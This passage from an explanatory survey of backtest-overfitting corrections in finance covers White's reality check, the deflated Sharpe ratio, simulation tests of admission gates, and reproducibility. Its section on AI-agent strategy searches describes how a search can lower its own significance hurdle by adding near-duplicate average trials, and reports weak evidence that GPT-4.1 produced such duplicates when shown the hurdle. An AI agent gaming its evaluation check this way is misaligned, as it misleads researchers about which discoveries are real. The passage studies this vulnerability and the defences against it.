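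Another remedy is to repeat the test in a new market without changing the design. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* includes a rerun on 2,000 US shares, where trained and frozen circuits again performed alike, although every version lost money. A new market is a good check on a method developed elsewhere, as Cakici and co-authors showed by testing a US forecasting result in 42 other countries. The check is not fully independent, because markets rise and fall together and researchers know the history of the large ones.

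Sealing a test set is a quicker remedy, but a weaker one. The organiser of an image-recognition competition can keep the correct answers secret, but past share prices are public, so a seal shows only that the researchers' code did not read them. A test set can also be sealed only once. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose that their AI research assistant had seen two sets of test-period statistics before they designed their later exploratory analyses, and that this influenced the design.

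Language models may know the outcomes too. To prevent this, Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names, people, dates and price moves from the news, then asked each model to pick the company from four candidates in the same industry. Guessing from how often each company was in the news would have been right 28% of the time, while the commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time. Recognising a company isn't the same as remembering its returns, but hiding names clearly doesn't turn an old test period into unseen data.

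### White's reality check

Researchers who have tried many strategies can correct the best one's result for the number they tried. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, does this using each strategy's daily return minus the baseline's.

1. Calculate the average advantage $\bar d_k$ of each strategy and record the largest, $V=\max_k\sqrt{T}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, with repeats, until there are $T$ days. Use the same days for every strategy, so that similar strategies stay similar.
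3. Calculate each strategy's average $\bar d_k^*$ in the artificial history and subtract its real average. This gives every strategy a true advantage of zero. Record the largest, $V^*=\max_k\sqrt{T}\,(\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k)$.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$.

Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies is 2.8 standard errors above the baseline. Tested alone, it would have a p-value of 0.3%. But the best of 100 worthless strategies would do at least as well 23% of the time, and the reality check would give a p-value of about that size. If the researcher included only ten of the strategies in the test, among them the winner, the p-value would be about 2.5%, below the usual 5% threshold.

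In 2005 Peter Hansen refined the method into the test of superior predictive ability, or SPA test, which prevents a few very poor or volatile strategies from making a good one look insignificant. Sullivan, Timmermann and White had already applied the reality check to nearly 8,000 trading rules on about a century of prices for the Dow Jones index. The best rule up to 1986 passed easily, but it had no significant advantage in the next ten years. The check corrects for luck in searching many rules, but it can't show whether a real pattern will continue.

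### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The reality check requires the returns of every strategy. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, requires only the winner's returns, the number of strategies tried and the variance of their Sharpe ratios. It estimates the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio is above the ratio expected from luck alone.

The first step is to calculate that lucky ratio, $SR_0$, by multiplying the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios by the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is the part of Bailey and colleagues' formula in square brackets. The second step is to compare it with the winner's ratio $SR$:

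$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right).$$

Both ratios are daily, and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The denominator adjusts for the shape of the winner's returns. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is above 3 if extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. Either condition makes a measured Sharpe ratio less reliable.

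Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 6, and the trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected maximum of 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations, so luck alone would produce an annual ratio of about 1.27. Dividing 1.5 and 1.27 by $\sqrt{252}$ gives daily ratios of 0.0945 and 0.0797. Multiplying their difference by $\sqrt{1259}$ gives 0.52, and dividing that by 1.03 to adjust for skewness and kurtosis gives 0.51. The deflated Sharpe ratio is $\Phi(0.51)$, or 70%, below the usual requirement of 95%.

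| Trials counted | Annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 70% |

A researcher who tried 100 strategies but admits to five would pass easily, and nobody could detect this from the winner's returns.

The deflated ratio also depends on the variance of the trials. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, changing how this variance was estimated raised the best ratio from 0.012 to 0.17. Both figures are far below 0.95, but in a closer case the choice of method could decide the result. The calculation counted 55 configurations and left out 20 run as extra checks. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates the variance from seven versions of a strategy's exit rule, the only ones the researchers could rerun. They had also varied the entry rules and position limits. If the missing versions differed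 more from one another than these seven did, the true hurdle was higher.

A better approach is to count trials automatically. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that records every strategy it backtests and takes the count and the variance from this record. Dehkordi and colleagues also kept a log, which held 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies, and the best deflated ratio was 0.024. But a log can't include other teams' attempts, or ideas that a researcher rejected after reading about someone else's failure.

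Nikolopoulos points out that the reality check and the SPA test both assume that the researcher knows the number of trials, which is often impossible with adaptive methods, and therefore proposes running the whole research process, including data preparation, tuning and selection, on artificial markets with no predictability. If the process still finds significant profits on later data, it is faulty, however many trials it involved. The test can also expose leaks, which a correction for the number of trials can't do. But researchers have to automate every step, and decisions they make after looking at real results are hard to repeat on artificial data.

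### Do the corrections reject the right strategies?

A strict test reduces false discoveries just by accepting fewer strategies, so a low acceptance rate isn't evidence that the test works. To address this, Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted five real strategies among 35 worthless ones in simulated data. A program adopted the best strategy only if it passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and profits in at least three of four sub-periods. For comparison, Zheng also adopted the best strategy at random, at the same rate.

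| Average t-statistic of the real strategies | Best strategy is worthless | Runs in which a strategy passed the tests | Worthless among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Random adoption ignores quality, so it should on average produce the same share of worthless strategies as the second column. In the second row, the tests let through about 19 strategies in 400 runs, and none was worthless. If the tests could not tell good strategies from worthless ones, the chance of this would be about 0.5%. The first row has only about seven adoptions, too few to judge. In the last two rows the best strategy was almost always real, so the tests only caused the program to miss good strategies. With weak signals, avoiding worthless strategies meant adopting nothing in more than 95% of the runs.

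Zheng also found that these tests become useless if researchers apply them to a strategy's total return instead of its return above the market, because the market's swings obscure the strategy's contribution. In a version of the simulation that used actual market returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4. After Zheng switched to returns above the market, the program adopted a real strategy in 98% of the runs with a t-statistic of 4. The error is easy to miss because the output looks the same as when a search finds nothing.

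### Searches that can lower their own hurdle

AI agents can now propose, backtest and revise hundreds of strategies. Researchers usually apply the deflated Sharpe ratio after such a search. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built the correction into the search, so a strategy counted as a discovery only if it beat the hurdle for the trials so far. This creates a new problem, because the search can change the hurdle.

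The hurdle is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios times the expected maximum for their number. A mediocre trial, with a ratio near the average, raises the expected maximum slightly but lowers the standard deviation more. Gençay showed that with $N$ trials, one more at the average changes the hurdle by a proportion of about

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right).$$

Suppose a search runs 30 trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 1.04. If the search adds 30 more trials that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35, the expected maximum rises from 2.07 to 2.35 standard deviations, and the hurdle drops to 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 would have failed before the extra trials but would now pass.

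Gençay reproduced the effect by adding 30 near-copies of average strategies to 12 recorded searches. The hurdle fell by a median of 0.18. It fell by only 0.05 when a minimum value for the variance was set in advance, and it did not fall under a rule that kept it at its highest past level. After the additions, a strategy passed the hurdle in four of the 12 searches with neither defence in place, and in one search under each defence.

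There is only weak evidence that language models exploit this unprompted. When Gençay showed GPT-4.1 the hurdle, 69% of its proposals were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only raw performance and 64% under a hurdle that could not fall. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but there were only three searches for each condition.

The main experiment compared searches with and without the hurdle. Each could try 100 strategies, mostly on US shares from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay then tested any selected strategy on data from 2022 to 2025. All 16 searches without the hurdle reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported finding nothing. On the later data, no selected strategy in either group had a Sharpe ratio significantly above zero. With four years of data the standard error is about 0.5, so even a strategy with a true ratio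 of 0.9 would often fail this test. The experiment shows that the hurdle stops searches from reporting weak strategies, but not whether a good strategy would clear it. Zheng's simulations suggest that many would not.

A search can also save money by stopping once its best result has stayed below the hurdle for three trials in a row. With this rule, searches ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80.

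The hurdle may be too strict, because by one measure the 100 strategies in a search were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. Gençay still advises against using this smaller effective number during the search. Adding near-copies of strategies would reduce both the effective number and the standard deviation, making the hurdle even easier to lower.

### Reporting protocols and shared code

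All of these corrections depend on what researchers disclose. In their checklist, Dehkordi and colleagues ask researchers to open the test data only once, record when each input became public, hide company identities, choose models on validation data only, freeze the plan and log every trial. Gençay went further by storing the record of each search in a form that lets others recalculate every acceptance decision exactly.

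*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* provides such a record. It lists eight changes that the researchers made after seeing results, including corrections to their significance tests. They had planned to use the final test data once for each model but opened it three times, the last time because they had not saved the version of the code that produced their September 2026 results. Two months later, they could not reproduce any of the September runs with the code that they released. For the same model, the Sharpe ratios of individual runs had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.82 between the two attempts, though the study's conclusions still held.

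Rerunning a finance study's code often fails to reproduce its results exactly. Pérignon and co-authors (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, reran the code of 168 research teams that had answered six questions with the same data. The code reproduced the teams' results exactly only 52% of the time.

Journal policies can raise the rate. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar et al., 2024) checked nearly 500 articles from a journal that covers finance among other fields. The journal began to require data and code in 2019. Before then, only 12% of articles supplied them, and reviewers could largely reproduce 55% of those. Under the new policy, they could largely reproduce 68% of all articles, and more than 95% of those for which they could obtain the data and run the software. Missing data were the main obstacle, and finance research often relies on data that authors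 are not allowed to share. Dehkordi and colleagues, for example, published their code but could not release their news data.

A reproducible study can still be wrong, because a leak produces the same inflated result every time. Shared code helps more by letting outsiders find such mistakes, as they did in the mutual-fund and fraud studies. According to Gow, whom Klein quotes, the published code for a since-retracted economics article by Boissel and Matray contained a line that divided certain estimates by 1.8, which improved a chart supporting the article's argument. The responding author called the line a coding error.

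Shared code can also spread mistakes. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight, and researchers have to adjust earlier prices to match. According to *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, publicly circulated programs for the Tokyo data apply this adjustment in the wrong direction in time. The data contain 16 daily price moves larger than 30% with the correct method, 718 with no adjustment, and 1,418 with the circulated method.
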